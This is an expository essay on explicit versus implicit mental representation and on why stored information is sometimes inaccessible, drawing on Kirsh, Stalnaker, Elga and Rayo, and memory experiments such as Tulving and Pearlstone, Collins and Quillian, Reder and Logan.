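Chandler thinks it would be better to credit the chess program with a tacit desire than with a belief. On this view, the program wants its queen out early because getting the queen out is a function of its behaviour. This fits a program whose author wrote the instruction on purpose, but not the programs with badly designed scoring or mediocre tactics, whose authors would regard the early queen as a fault.

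### Measuring explicitness by speed

Most people think of explicit information as being like words on a page. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh found this model misleading in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), a paper that set off much of the later debate. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four marks of explicitness that Kirsh found in written words. A word has a definite place, it keeps its meaning when someone moves it to another sentence, that meaning is definite, and anyone who knows the language can understand it directly, without translating or interpreting.

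Information can have some of these marks without the others. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence, meaning that police officers whom other officers monitor also monitor officers. Every word has its place on the page, but few readers can take in the meaning directly. The encrypted letter also has a definite place and content, but its owner can't read it.

An artificial neural network can quickly use the information it stores, even though the pieces don't have separate locations. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between many simple units, and each connection helps store many pieces of information.

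In response to such cases, Kirsh argued that explicitness has less to do with structure than with use. Steiner quotes his claim that it "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" or otherwise used.

Arithmetic shows why structure alone is a poor guide to whether information is explicit. "The fifth root of 3,125" stands for the same number as "5", but most readers have to calculate to find that out. In decimal notation, the final 6 of 232,345,456 shows that the number is even. In base three, where each place is worth three times the place to its right, a reader has to count the 1s among all eighteen digits, because the number is even exactly when there is an even number of them. Both numerals have a definite place and meaning, and both determine that the number is even, but a reader can see this at a glance only in the decimal numeral.

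Kirsh took his standard of quickness from computer science. A process runs in *constant time* if there is a fixed limit on how many steps it takes, however large the input is. Checking whether a decimal number is even meets this standard if the reader can go straight to the last digit, because the check then takes no more steps for three thousand digits than for three.

Checking whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding its digits does not take constant time, because a number twice as long needs about twice as many additions. The time needed to find prime factors by trying the primes in order grows much faster. A six-digit number may require trying all 168 primes below 1,000, and a twelve-digit number all 78,498 primes below a million. By the constant-time standard, then, a decimal numeral makes explicit whether the number is even, but not what its prime factors are.

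A fixed limit could still be very long, since a process that always took ten years would run in constant time. According to Steiner, Kirsh also required that a symbol fit within the attention span of whoever or whatever reads it.

How explicit information is depends on the reader. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 will see at once that the fifth root of 3,125 is 5. Learning has made the information explicit for her, although the expression on the page has not changed.

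### What happens to the forgotten name

If explicit storage and quick access are independent, a woman can have a classmate's name stored explicitly and still fail to recall it at a reunion. By Kirsh's measure, she doesn't have the name explicitly if she can't recall it quickly, however distinct its trace in her brain may be. When she remembers it later, the name becomes explicit, though the trace may not have changed.

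The even number is a less straightforward case because Steiner reads Kirsh as requiring a distinct physical item as well as quick access. Before anyone shows the woman 232,345,456, she has no numeral for it in memory, so she doesn't explicitly represent that it is even. Once she sees the numeral, she can read the answer from it in constant time.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin go further and drop the requirement of a distinct item. For Clark, whether information is explicit depends on how easily a system can use it and in how many ways, so "explicit" comes close to meaning "accessible". The woman can easily tell whether a number is even, and she can use the answer to share out coins, check a sum or win a bet. Clark therefore seems to have little reason to deny that she had the information explicitly all along.

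When someone can't answer a question, psychologists want to know whether she lacks the information or has it but can't reach it. If "explicitly stored" implies "quickly reached", they need another term for information she has but can't reach quickly, such as a name that takes her several minutes to recall.

Steiner similarly complains that Kirsh, Clark and Clapin offer a theory of access where they should have offered a theory of what is physically present. Some specialised brain systems have representations in a distinct format that affect behaviour, but the rest of the mind can't use them. On Clark's view these are not explicit, because they can't be used in enough different ways. Steiner also objects that the view ignores the difference between information someone is using and information she could use.

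On Steiner's definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if it has a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that moment has the function of carrying that content. The structure may share neurons with many others, as long as no other active structure consists of exactly the same neurons.

The example of specialised systems counts against Clark, but Kirsh could reply that his measure is relative to the reader, and such a system may read its own representations very quickly even though the person can't. A structural account can't leave readers out altogether either. Dennett's definition already requires a mechanism for reading the object, which raises the question of how well the mechanism has to work.

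Chandler thinks this question about speed makes little difference, because information becomes explicit once a system has extracted and used it. Until then it is only "potentially explicit". But this concedes a good deal to Kirsh, since it means a stored sentence can convey information that is not yet explicit.

### Hadley's reply

Kirsh had argued that our intuitions about what is explicit are inconsistent as well as confused. In 1995, the computer scientist Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not shown this. Hadley also argued that constant time is much too strict a standard for explicitness, because hardly any natural-language sentence would meet it.

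Sentences do not easily meet the standard, because a reader has to work out how the words fit together, and a longer sentence generally takes more steps. "It is raining" takes very few. "The man who sold my sister the car that broke down is a dentist" takes more, and a writer can add any number of further clauses. Yet a plain written sentence seems an obvious example of explicit information.

Kirsh might reply that nobody has to read endless sentences, and that there is a fixed limit on the steps needed to read any sentence of up to thirty words. But by the same reasoning, prime factors would be explicit too. Anyone factoring a five-digit number has to try at most 65 primes, so the numeral 75,563 would explicitly encode its prime factors, 19, 41 and 97.

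Constant time describes how the work grows as inputs get larger, so it can't determine whether information is explicit in a single number or sentence. To avoid counting a number's factors as explicit, Kirsh would have to rely on the reader's attention span, and therefore on how much work the reader can do before losing track.

Hadley's objection therefore shows that constant time can't be the cutoff for explicitness, but it doesn't rule out a more modest part of Kirsh's view, that how explicit a piece of information is can depend on how much work a particular reader must do to extract it. Hadley's defence of sentences is compatible with this, since a sentence may convey one thing plainly and another only after a long calculation.

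Hadley designed his definitions of "explicit" and "implicit" to preserve most of our firm judgements about clear cases. He argued that they also keep a debate in cognitive science meaningful. Classicists, who hold that the mind works on explicit symbols, disagree with connectionists, who model the mind on neural networks, about whether people represent their beliefs and rules explicitly. This debate makes sense only if "explicit" has a coherent meaning.

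Monge Martínez (1998), in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, offers a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. On a view of this kind, the woman at the reunion can have a distinct representation of her classmate's name that is not very explicit at that moment. Someone who never learned the name has no such representation, although neither of them can say the name at the reunion.

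## Why is stored information sometimes out of reach?

The woman at the school reunion has her classmate's name in memory but can't say it. The sentence storage model makes this puzzling. If she believes his name is Martin because a sentence to that effect is stored in her head, it isn't obvious why she can't read it off.

Robert Stalnaker argued in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) that treating knowledge as stored sentences leaves out the work of finding them. He was examining a common assumption in formal theories of knowledge, that people know everything that follows logically from what they know. The usual explanation for why nobody does is that working out consequences takes effort, and Stalnaker pointed out that looking up stored information takes effort too.

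### Searching is a kind of computation

Suppose a woman's memory consists of a hundred thousand mental sentences, and a friend asks who taught her geography. One sentence has the answer, but she can't use it until some process picks it out from the other 99,999. That process has to start from the friend's question, try some sentences before others, and stop at one that fits. This takes time and can fail. The search is a computation, just as working out a sum is, so finding a stored sentence can take more computation than deriving an unstored one.

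The effort needed to find stored information can vary greatly, as an example from Elga and Rayo shows. In the early 1980s, before anyone could search telephone numbers online, computer hackers prized "reverse phone books", which listed the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but in order of number. A hacker who planned to swindle information out of whoever answered a certain number could first look up the person's name, then use it to win their confidence. With an ordinary phone book, he would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name.

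In a phone book with 100,000 listings sorted by name, someone who has a name and wants the number can open the book in the middle, see which half contains the name, and repeat this with that half. She will reach a single listing in at most seventeen steps, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Someone who has the number and wants the name must read the listings one by one, which takes about fourteen hours on average at one listing a second. A phone book sorted by number would contain exactly the same information, and every listing is explicit in both.

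Organising stored sentences well would not always avoid such trouble, because an order that suits one kind of question rarely suits the others. A reverse phone book is little help for finding a friend's number. Keeping both books takes twice the paper, and a question about who lives in a certain street would need a third. Elga and Rayo note that database designers are used to this problem, since making information easy to reach for one purpose often makes it harder to reach for another. Human memory can have the same limitation. Their character Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but, when asked about that apartment, can't name the person who lives there.

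People can't search everything they know each time they need a piece of information. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) draws on the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued in 1983 that quickly finding the memories relevant to the present situation is a hard computational problem that creatures with minds like ours constantly face. They need a small short-term store that they can search fast, though not exhaustively, and rules of thumb for narrowing the search. These rules sometimes miss relevant memories and work differently in different circumstances, so Elga and Rayo expect people to be able to reach different information at different times.

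Stalnaker also considers thoughts that people are having now. When a woman dials a number from a business card, each digit is available to her as she presses the key, but she forgets it a few seconds later and may never store it. People can also store a sentence that they can't use. Stalnaker concludes that the distinction between explicit and implicit belief can't replace the distinction between accessible and inaccessible information. A theory of what people do has to include the second distinction, because people act on the information they can access.

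Stalnaker distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "implicit" in response to the suggestion that a person's explicit and implicit beliefs together make up the information they can access. In the broad sense, a person implicitly believes every consequence of what they have stored. Logicians like this sense because it obeys tidy rules, but most of those consequences are beyond anybody's reach. The narrow sense covers only the easy inferences and seems much closer to access.

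The narrow sense still gives the wrong result in the reunion case. If the woman has stored the classmate's name and knows who Martin Luther was, it follows in one trivial step that the classmate shared a first name with a religious reformer. She can't say this either, because she can't recall the classmate's name. A defender could require that the premises be easy to find as well as easy to reason from. That would fix the definition, but it would then classify information by ease of access alone, regardless of whether the woman had stored it or had to infer it.

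### A machine that answers questions

To avoid treating knowledge as stored sentences, Stalnaker describes a machine that answers questions. It may contain lists, maps, axioms or look-up tables. As a first attempt, he suggests that the machine knows whatever it can answer, regardless of which of these its builders put inside.

Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, had already described a man who might work in this way. Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than it is to London. When he wants to go from Edinburgh to one of those cities and cares only about keeping the trip short, he goes to Liverpool. If asked whether he has this belief, he says "yes" without hesitation. But perhaps he has no sentence about the distances in memory, and instead consults a mental map when he plans a trip or hears the question. Stalnaker thinks it would be absurd to tell Angus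 on these grounds that he doesn't have the belief.

Like the map of the solar system, Angus's map would replace a long list. A map of fifty towns would settle 58,800 comparisons like his, apart from any ties, since each town can be the starting point and the other 49 form 1,176 pairs. A machine with the map and a ruler would do as well as one with the list, though a little more slowly.

Stalnaker judges the machine by its answers rather than its contents because a state can carry information without being a belief. In the 1990 paper, a state carries the information that something is so if that fact causes the state and the state would not have occurred without it. By this standard, a tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree cannot use it. Stalnaker adds that a state is a belief only if its information is available to help determine how the believer acts to get what she wants.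 Answering questions is a simple case of acting on information, so a machine that only answers questions is a convenient place to start.

The ability to answer a question comes in degrees, which Stalnaker illustrates with arithmetic. A person asked for 47 times 100 just puts two zeros after the 47. Asked whether 385 is prime, she may need a moment to notice that it ends in 5 and is therefore divisible by 5. To find the prime factors of 75,563, she needs pencil, paper and time. She can get all three right, so if knowing something means being able to answer eventually, she knew the factors before she picked up the pencil. By the same standard, a machine with a sound method for finding factors would know the factors of a thousand-digit number, even if the search would take longer than the machine could last.

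What the machine can answer also depends on how someone phrases the question, since checking factors is quicker than finding them. Stalnaker's example is 1,591. A person who looks for its prime factors by trying the primes in order will succeed at the twelfth, 37, and dividing by it gives 43. If someone asks her whether the factors are 37 and 43, she needs only one multiplication, which she can simplify to (40 − 3) × (40 + 3) = 1,600 − 9.

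It is tempting to say that the easier question gives the answer away. That isn't quite right, since the questioner might have suggested 23 and 67, which make 1,541, and the person would have had to notice the mistake. She contributes a yes or a no. The questioner contributes the two numbers, and those are what took her twelve divisions to find. (Someone who happened to notice that 1,591 is 9 short of 1,600 could have found both factors without trying any primes at all.)

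Information may also be ready for one kind of action but not for another. A strong chess player may see at once where her knight should go but be unable to explain why. Someone who judged her only by her explanations would say that she doesn't know what makes the move good, even though she chooses moves for which there are excellent reasons, game after game. People use what they know in many ways besides talking, but Stalnaker's machine can only give answers, so it has no counterpart to moving the knight.

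A sceptic could say that the chess player has good habits but no information about why they work. Cummins argued this about the program that brings its queen out early because an instruction makes it do so. The argument is less convincing for a player who adapts her moves to positions she has never seen, but it isn't easy to refute from her play alone.

### How quick is quick enough?

Stalnaker's answer to the problem of degrees is that context determines how easily a person must be able to produce an answer before others can rightly say that she has the information. If a pilot in a flight simulator takes a minute to recall the drill for an engine fire, her examiner will say that she doesn't know it, but when he marks her written paper, he will say that she does. On Stalnaker's view, the examiner doesn't contradict himself, because he applies a different standard in each case.

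This seems right about how people talk, but it leaves some questions open, including whose context counts. The examiner who gave the pilot full marks might tell a colleague that she knows the drill while she is in the air with an engine on fire, unable to remember what to do. She has the information by the standard of his task but not by the standard of hers. Someone who wants to predict what happens to the aircraft should use her standard, but it is less clear that the examiner has said anything false.

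The threshold also has to apply to the work as a whole, not to each step. Elga and Rayo observe that many proofs and calculations reach conclusions that are not obvious through steps that are. Finding the factors of 75,563 is an example, since each division is easy. If an easy step could never take a person from what is within her reach to what is beyond it, the factors would be as accessible to her as the number itself. They are not, so some easy step must do this. If she has ten seconds and each step takes one second, she can reach the tenth conclusion but not the eleventh, even though the eleventh step is as easy as the tenth.

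*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises the same problem for abilities. It considers the suggestion that knowing the rules of bridge means having an internal method for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable amount of time. It then seems natural to add that anyone who can efficiently compute each of two functions can also efficiently compute their sum. But applying enough rules like this repeatedly seems to imply that an agent could efficiently compute anything.

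The rule would not hold under a fixed time limit, because a person might have time to produce either of two values but not their sum. If she has ten seconds and computing each function takes her six, she can produce either value in time, but the total would take her more than twelve. Similarly, diners who can see every price on a long bill often don't know the total.

Even a very short calculation can be more than someone can reasonably be expected to have worked out. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who is about to receive a card from a full, shuffled pack. She gives the right chances for an ace (4 in 52), a heart (13 in 52) and the ace of hearts (1 in 52). These imply that her chance of getting an ace or a heart is 16 in 52 (4 + 13 − 1 = 16), but in many settings nobody would call her unreasonable for not having worked that out. Elga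 and Rayo expect what ordinary people find obvious to be too messy for a concise formula, and they doubt that any single standard would suit every discussion.

Their doubt supports Stalnaker's appeal to context, but it also shows how little we can predict from it. We can accept that context sets the limit without knowing what the limit is in a given case, or whether to measure it in seconds, steps or effort.

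A threshold also doesn't account for how access depends on the question and the action. Given the same amount of time, Jack can answer one question but not the other. The chess player might still be unable to explain her move after an hour. A description of what information people can use therefore has to include what they are using it for. Stalnaker himself draws this conclusion, noting that a person can store information in a form that makes it accessible for some purposes but not for others.

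### A word that ends in "mt"

Finding the factors of 75,563 takes many steps, but Elga and Rayo discuss a puzzle that takes hardly any: is there an English word that ends in "mt"?

One puzzle is to find an English word that ends in "mt". The answer is "dreamt". Most people who speak English well know this word and can spell it. If someone had told them that it ends in "mt" before they heard the puzzle, they might well have thought, "I knew that already." The puzzle should therefore be trivial, but people find it hard even though they have the information that solves it before they start. Elga and Rayo call this a metapuzzle.

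Elga and Rayo trace both the puzzle and the "I knew that already" argument to a 1978 paper by Lawrence Powers, whose example used the word "deny". Other philosophers have made up their own versions. Mark Crimmins used the question "Do geese see God?", which a person can spell correctly without noticing that it reads the same backwards.

The phone book suggests why "dreamt" is hard to find. An ordinary dictionary contains the word, but someone who has only the last two letters must search the whole dictionary for it. A dictionary sorted from the last letter backwards would give the answer in seconds. People presumably have no good mental index of words by their last two letters. Someone who knows 40,000 words, and could recall and check one every second, would need about eleven hours to go through them all. In practice, people try words that sound promising, and "dreamt" may not be among them,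 since many would think of "dreamed" first.

In their later paper, Elga and Rayo present the puzzle by comparing two people looking at a crossword in which four empty squares come before M and T. One writes D, R, E and A, while the other is stumped and leaves the squares blank. Both know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, could use it correctly in an essay, and would say "yes" if asked whether it is a word ending in "mt". Since they know the same relevant facts, listing those facts can't explain why only one of them fills in the squares. Elga and Rayo conclude that a theorist must also say what each person can use the information for.

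### Does the solver learn anything?

When the solver finally thinks of "dreamt", it feels like a discovery. According to Elga and Rayo, she had the information all along, and it has now become accessible for a new purpose, answering the question about words ending in "mt". They mention that some people will say she has also acquired new information. They doubt it, but don't argue the point there.

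The best evidence on their side is that the solver has been told nothing new and could have spelled the word correctly a week ago. The "I knew that already" test is weaker evidence, because people tend to say this about many things once they have heard the answer.

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, or 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 3 divides 9*a*, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b* when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12. Schwarz writes that at no point could his daughter have said that she hadn't known what he was telling her.

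The other case is a chess game in which Schwarz makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. Someone could have explained to him that the opponent could move the bishop to a square that left him only two replies, each allowing checkmate. Schwarz already knew each of these facts. He says his problem was "one of access, not ignorance". If it had been ignorance, there should be some situation that he wrongly took to be possible, and he can't find a plausible candidate. For example, he never supposed that the bishop couldn't move.

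But suppose a woman is asked for an English word that ends in "mt", thinks for a minute, and says sincerely and confidently that there isn't one. Then she thinks of "dreamt" and admits she was wrong. A person who goes from a false opinion to a true one has normally learned something, in this case that some English word ends in "mt". This follows at once from the fact that "dreamt" does, but it is a different thought. Anyone who distinguishes beliefs as finely as sentences will say that she already had the belief about "dreamt" but lacked the more general one.

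Stalnaker would not distinguish them in this way, because he identifies a piece of information with the possibilities it rules out. In every possible situation where "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", some English word ends in "mt". So a person who has the information about "dreamt" gains nothing by adding that some word ends that way. On this view, her confident "no" shows that she was answering without the information, even though she would have used it in writing an essay.

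The idea that people gain new information looks more promising in mathematics. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends Stalnaker's proposal that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about sentences. For example, Ola doesn't seem to know that 5,801 is prime. According to the proposal, what she doesn't know is that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a truth. This fact about language could have been otherwise, so she rules out a possibility when she discovers it.

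But this doesn't help with "dreamt", because the information in that puzzle is about words from the start and the solver already has it. Soysal counts the puzzle-solver as a clear case of information being available for one purpose but not another. Even Ola's case raises the question of access. Suppose she knows that certain axioms are true and that certain rules lead from true sentences only to true ones. It follows from what she knows that every sentence anyone could derive from the axioms by those rules is true, including many that she has never considered or can't make up her mind about. Soysal's solution is to say that mathematical knowledge requires the computational ability to get at the information about the sentence, so an account that began with missing information needs a notion of access too.

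Some access failures occur even when a person has already found the relevant information. Soysal objects to the idea that Ola's axioms must be in separate compartments of her mind. She may have both in front of her for a single task and still not see what they imply. Schwarz complains for a similar reason that existing models of divided minds are too crude. A person can often put two or three facts together and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. When he blundered at chess, every piece was in plain view, so a better index would not have helped him the way it would help someone looking for "dreamt".

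The example of the woman who said "no" partly supports both sides. She now accepts a claim she rejected a minute ago, so in an ordinary sense she has learned that an English word can end in "mt". But she learned it without new evidence, by thinking of a word she has probably been able to spell since she was at school.

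## When do people retrieve an answer, and when do they work it out?

A person who says that 232,345,456 is even must have worked it out, while someone who comes up with the name "Martin" must have remembered it. For most answers, it is harder to tell which happened. Someone who agrees that canaries have skin may have stored that fact, or she may have stored the facts that canaries are animals and that animals have skin, and combined them when asked. She answers "yes" either way and probably couldn't say which she did.

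Psychologists can't directly observe whether someone retrieved an answer or worked it out, so they vary the conditions under which people answer. They may give people a hint, time their answers, let them practise, make them wait two days or reword the problem.

### Words that come back with a hint

People who hear a long list of familiar words and then try to repeat it will leave some out. They may have lost those words, or they may still have them in memory but be unable to retrieve them. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tried to find out which by testing 929 high-school students in the Toronto area.

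The students heard a tape recording of a list once. Its words were grouped under headings, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students had to remember the words but not the headings. A list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four under each heading. Afterwards, half the students in each class got a booklet of blank lines to fill in and the other half got one with the headings printed in it, but they hadn't been told which kind to expect.

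Students who could see the headings recalled more words from every list, though on the easiest one (twelve words under three headings) the difference was small enough to be chance. The headings helped most when there were 48 words, each with its own heading. Students who could see the headings recalled about 35 of those words, and students with blank lines recalled about 16.

Both halves of a class heard the same words in the same way, so on average they had stored the same amount when they opened their booklets. The students given blank lines must therefore still have had in memory many of the words they left out.

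A heading can also help someone guess a word she hasn't stored. Anyone who reads "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using a list of 24 words under six headings. Students with the headings wrote 3.1 more words on average than students without them, and got 1.7 more right. In surveys that asked people to name members of such categories, the average word on this list had come up about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, 3.1 guesses would yield about 0.16 correct words, less than a tenth of the actual gain.

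As with the classmate's name, the students could not have worked out from anything else they knew that "cannon" had been on the tape.

The headings helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but didn't help them recall more words within a category. If a student recalled anything from a category that had several words, she recalled 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not she could see the headings. We would expect this if recall involves a search, as Stalnaker argued, with students using a heading to find a category as someone uses a name to find where to open the phone book.

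Koriat (2000) describes a related experiment from 1967, in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on a list of words they had studied. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. Someone who missed a word on the first test but wrote it down on the third, without seeing the list again, was like the woman who remembers the name while washing the dishes.

Tulving and Pearlstone call information "available" if it is in memory and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it. By their definition, only stored information can be accessible, whereas Elga and Rayo would count the fact that 232,345,456 is even as accessible to someone who has never stored it. Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment is very good evidence that people store information they can't retrieve, but it was not designed to test whether they can also access information that isn't in memory.

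### "A canary has skin"

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Ross Quillian was trying to write a program that could understand language. To save space, he stored each fact only once, at the most general level where it was true. The psychologist Alan Collins thought human memory might work the same way, and in 1969 the two published a test of this idea.

In their model, memory is a network of concepts. One link records that a canary is a bird, and another that a bird is an animal. The fact that canaries are yellow is stored at *canary*, but the fact that they have skin is stored at *animal*, because all animals have skin. Exceptions are stored at the concept they apply to, so the fact that ostriches can't fly is stored at *ostrich*. A person who reads "A canary is yellow" finds the answer at *canary*. To confirm "A canary has skin", she has to go from *canary* to *bird* and then to *animal*.

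Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences like these and asked them to press one button for true and another for false. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a manual for psychology students, each extra level added about 75 milliseconds to the time people took to confirm a true sentence. Confirming "A canary has skin" should then take about 150 milliseconds longer than confirming "A canary is yellow". The same held for statements about categories, such as "A canary is an animal" compared with "A canary is a bird".

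This looked like Harman's implicit belief caught in the act, with inferences so quick that only a clock could detect them.

But people also often use "canary" and "yellow" together, and they rarely mention a canary's skin. A person could have stored both facts directly and find the familiar one sooner. Carol Conrad reported in 1972 that differences in how often people associate a property with a thing accounted for much of what Collins and Quillian had attributed to levels.

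Cedrus, which makes software for such experiments, summarises a study by Rips, Shoben and Smith in which the effect of distance sometimes disappeared, and reversed when the category was *mammal*. People took longer to confirm that something was a mammal than that it was an animal, although *mammal* is closer in the network.

Smith, Shoben and Rips offered a different account in 1974, in which people answer by comparing features. To check whether an Airedale is an animal, a person considers that Airedales move by themselves, breathe and reproduce, as animals do, and answers yes. On this account, the speed of the answer depends on how much the two things resemble each other, not on how many levels of categories separate them. This explains why people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is.

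This dispute is partly about how people work out an answer rather than whether they have it stored, since a person who compares features also produces her answer on demand. A slow "yes" to "A canary has skin" could come from a chain of inferences, a comparison of features, or a directly stored fact that she rarely uses. Timing familiar sentences can't separate these explanations, because the experimenter doesn't know what the person has already learned about canaries.

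Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, dealt with this by teaching people categories they could not have met before. In the first experiment, people studied coloured shapes whose features formed a hidden hierarchy. In the second, they learned nested categories of imaginary bugs. Neither experiment found the increase in response time that Collins and Quillian's model requires for sentences linking more distant levels.

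In the third experiment, twenty students at New York University learned a tree of categories with nonsense names. They studied it one level at a time and redrew it from memory until they got every name in the right place. Then they judged sentences about which categories included which. They were more than a second faster on sentences that spanned the whole tree than on the others, although those should have been the slowest. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the students remembered which side of the drawing each name was on. There were only two names at the top, one on the left and one on the right, so picturing the drawing would be enough to answer any question about them.

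The expected pattern appeared only in the fourth experiment, in which 22 students memorised sixteen separate sentences and never saw the tree. They learned, for example, that all ZIMs are HOBNIKs, all HOBNIKs are FACNERs and all FACNERs are SUPs. The test included these sentences and others that followed from them.

| What the student had to judge | Average time for true sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
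| A sentence she had memorised ("All ZIMs are HOBNIKs") | 3.3 seconds | 87% |
| A consequence of two sentences ("All ZIMs are FACNERs") | 5.3 seconds | 67% |
| A consequence of three sentences ("All ZIMs are SUPs") | 6.9 seconds | 69% |

Here the times do separate stored answers from produced ones, because the experimenters had drilled the students on the first kind of sentence and never shown them the other two. A student could have worked out the consequences while studying, but with sixteen nonsense sentences to get through she had little reason to. The rise from 5.3 to 6.9 seconds is the most useful result, because a second inference should add time only if people make the inferences one after another, whereas anything memorised would be quicker than anything not memorised in any case.

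Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store facts in a hierarchy and infer others from them, but find this hard and avoid it when they can. People also seem unlikely to treat all facts the same way. Someone who works with killer whales may well have stored the fact that they breathe air, but nobody bothers to store the same fact about robins. If a friend says she has bought a muffelet, a new breed of dog, you will at once suppose that it has four legs and may chew slippers. You can't have retrieved these facts about muffelets, because you had none stored.

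People may use both methods on the same question. Hampton (1997) asked people to decide quickly whether things belonged to a category. They were faster with items that others often name as examples of the category, and also with items that are typical of it. When the task was easy, showing people the items beforehand changed only the effect of how often others name them. Making the wrong answers harder to reject mainly changed the effect of typicality. Hampton took the first effect as a sign that people retrieve an association, and the second as a sign that they judge similarity.

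Collins and Quillian's network remains influential despite the doubts about their evidence. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) still describes it as the foundation for many later symbolic models of memory. The review criticizes the network for a different reason, which is that someone has to enter all the links by hand. A network that already contains "a canary is a bird" can't explain how a person came to store that link but not the one between canaries and skin.

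### What the story said and what it probably said

People often don't need to remember exactly what they read. Lynne Reder's experiments, published in 1982, tested whether they try to remember it anyway. In one of her stories, the heir to a hamburger chain eats too many French fries, which he gets for free. The story doesn't mention where the fries come from, but a reader who is asked whether the heir got them from his family's restaurants will probably say yes.

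Reder asked some people whether a statement had appeared in the story they had read, and asked others only whether it was plausible given the story. Some of the plausible statements had appeared and some had not. People answered immediately after reading, twenty minutes later or two days later.

People who had to say whether a statement had appeared in the text became slower as time passed, as one would expect if they were searching for a fading memory, while people who had to judge whether it was plausible became faster. The plausibility group was slower at first but faster after two days. After a delay, people asked to recall the text also relied more on plausibility and accepted likely statements that they had never read.

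Reder's explanation is that people choose between searching memory for an answer and working it out. Just after reading, a person judging whether a statement is plausible searches memory for it first, because she has a good chance of finding it, and works out the answer only if the search fails. Two days later the search is rarely worthwhile, so she works out what is likely without searching first, which makes her quicker even though she remembers less.

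The delay distinguishes the strategies here. If people were simply retrieving the statements, they shouldn't have answered faster after two days of forgetting, because a sentence isn't easier to retrieve once the memory of it has faded. They still need to remember some of the story, though. A reader who had forgotten the hamburger chain as well as the fries couldn't judge the statement at all.

Pure cases of retrieval can also be hard to find. According to Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, most psychologists now think that remembering is partly construction.

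Anderson (1983) describes an experiment in which people memorised arbitrary facts linking a person with a place, such as a lawyer with a park, and then had to say whether they recognised particular pairings. The more facts they had learned about a person or a place, the longer they took, whether the right answer was yes or no. They couldn't have judged the pairings by plausibility, since a lawyer is as likely to be in a church as in a park. They had to search their memory for the link, and each additional link to the same person or place slowed the search.

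If people answered every question that way, those who knew a lot about a subject would be slow to answer questions about it, but experts usually aren't. Reder's second strategy could explain why, because the more a person knows about the heir and his habits, the more evidence she has for judging what he would probably do.

### Counting through the alphabet

Most people have never memorised which letter comes fourth after C, so they count D, E, F, G. In experiments that Gordon Logan published in 1988, people repeatedly judged whether equations such as "A + 2 = C" and "B + 3 = F" were true or false. They had to count at first, but with enough practice they remembered the answers.

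Getting faster isn't enough to show this, since people might just have become quicker at counting or pressing the button. Logan looked at how the time depended on the number in the equation. Suppose a beginner takes one second to read the equation and respond, plus half a second to count each letter. For a number *n*, her time in seconds is 1 + 0.5*n*. She needs 2 seconds when the number is 2 and 3.5 seconds when it is 5. On a graph of time against number, the points lie on a line with a slope of half a second per letter.

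If practice only made her quicker at reading and pressing, both times would fall by the same amount and the slope would not change. If it made her count twice as fast, she would need 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, and the line would be flatter but still rise. If she remembers that A + 5 is F, however, she doesn't need to count. Answering should then take her no longer than remembering that A + 2 is C, and the line would be flat. Logan found that the slope fell steeply with practice. In a later study with Stuart Klapp, people who had practised with some letters went back to counting when they met others, so they had memorised particular answers and hadn't just become better at the alphabet.

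Logan explained the change as a race. Each time a person solves "A + 2", she stores a separate trace of the answer. When she sees the equation again, she starts counting while all the traces start coming back, and she gives whichever answer arrives first. If each trace takes between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to come back, with all times in that range equally likely, a single trace takes one second on average. The quickest of nine takes 0.6 seconds on average, and the quickest of ninety-nine takes 0.51. The first few repetitions therefore save her much more time than later ones, as is usual with practice.

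This is the clearest case of an answer moving from one row of the table to the other. At first the person works out "A + 2 = C" by counting, and with practice she comes to store the answer. The slope shows roughly when this happened. She can still count, so she could work out the answer again if she forgot it.

Children seem to go through the same change with ordinary sums. To add 3 and 5, a child may hold up fingers for both numbers and count them all. Later she discovers that she can start at 5 and count on three more. As *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts, Groen and Parkman found that first-graders' response times depended mainly on the smaller number and rose by about 410 milliseconds per unit, as they would if the children were counting on from the larger number. For adults the increase was only 20 milliseconds per unit. Groen and Parkman thought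 nobody could count that fast and proposed that adults retrieve the sums from memory.

However, an average slope can hide a mix of methods. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* points out that children usually use several methods during the same period. A child who solves half her sums by counting and remembers the answers to the other half will have an average slope of about 205 milliseconds, the same as a child who always counts but does it twice as fast. Similarly, adults would show a slope of 20 milliseconds if they remembered nineteen answers out of twenty and worked out the twentieth by counting at 400 milliseconds a unit.

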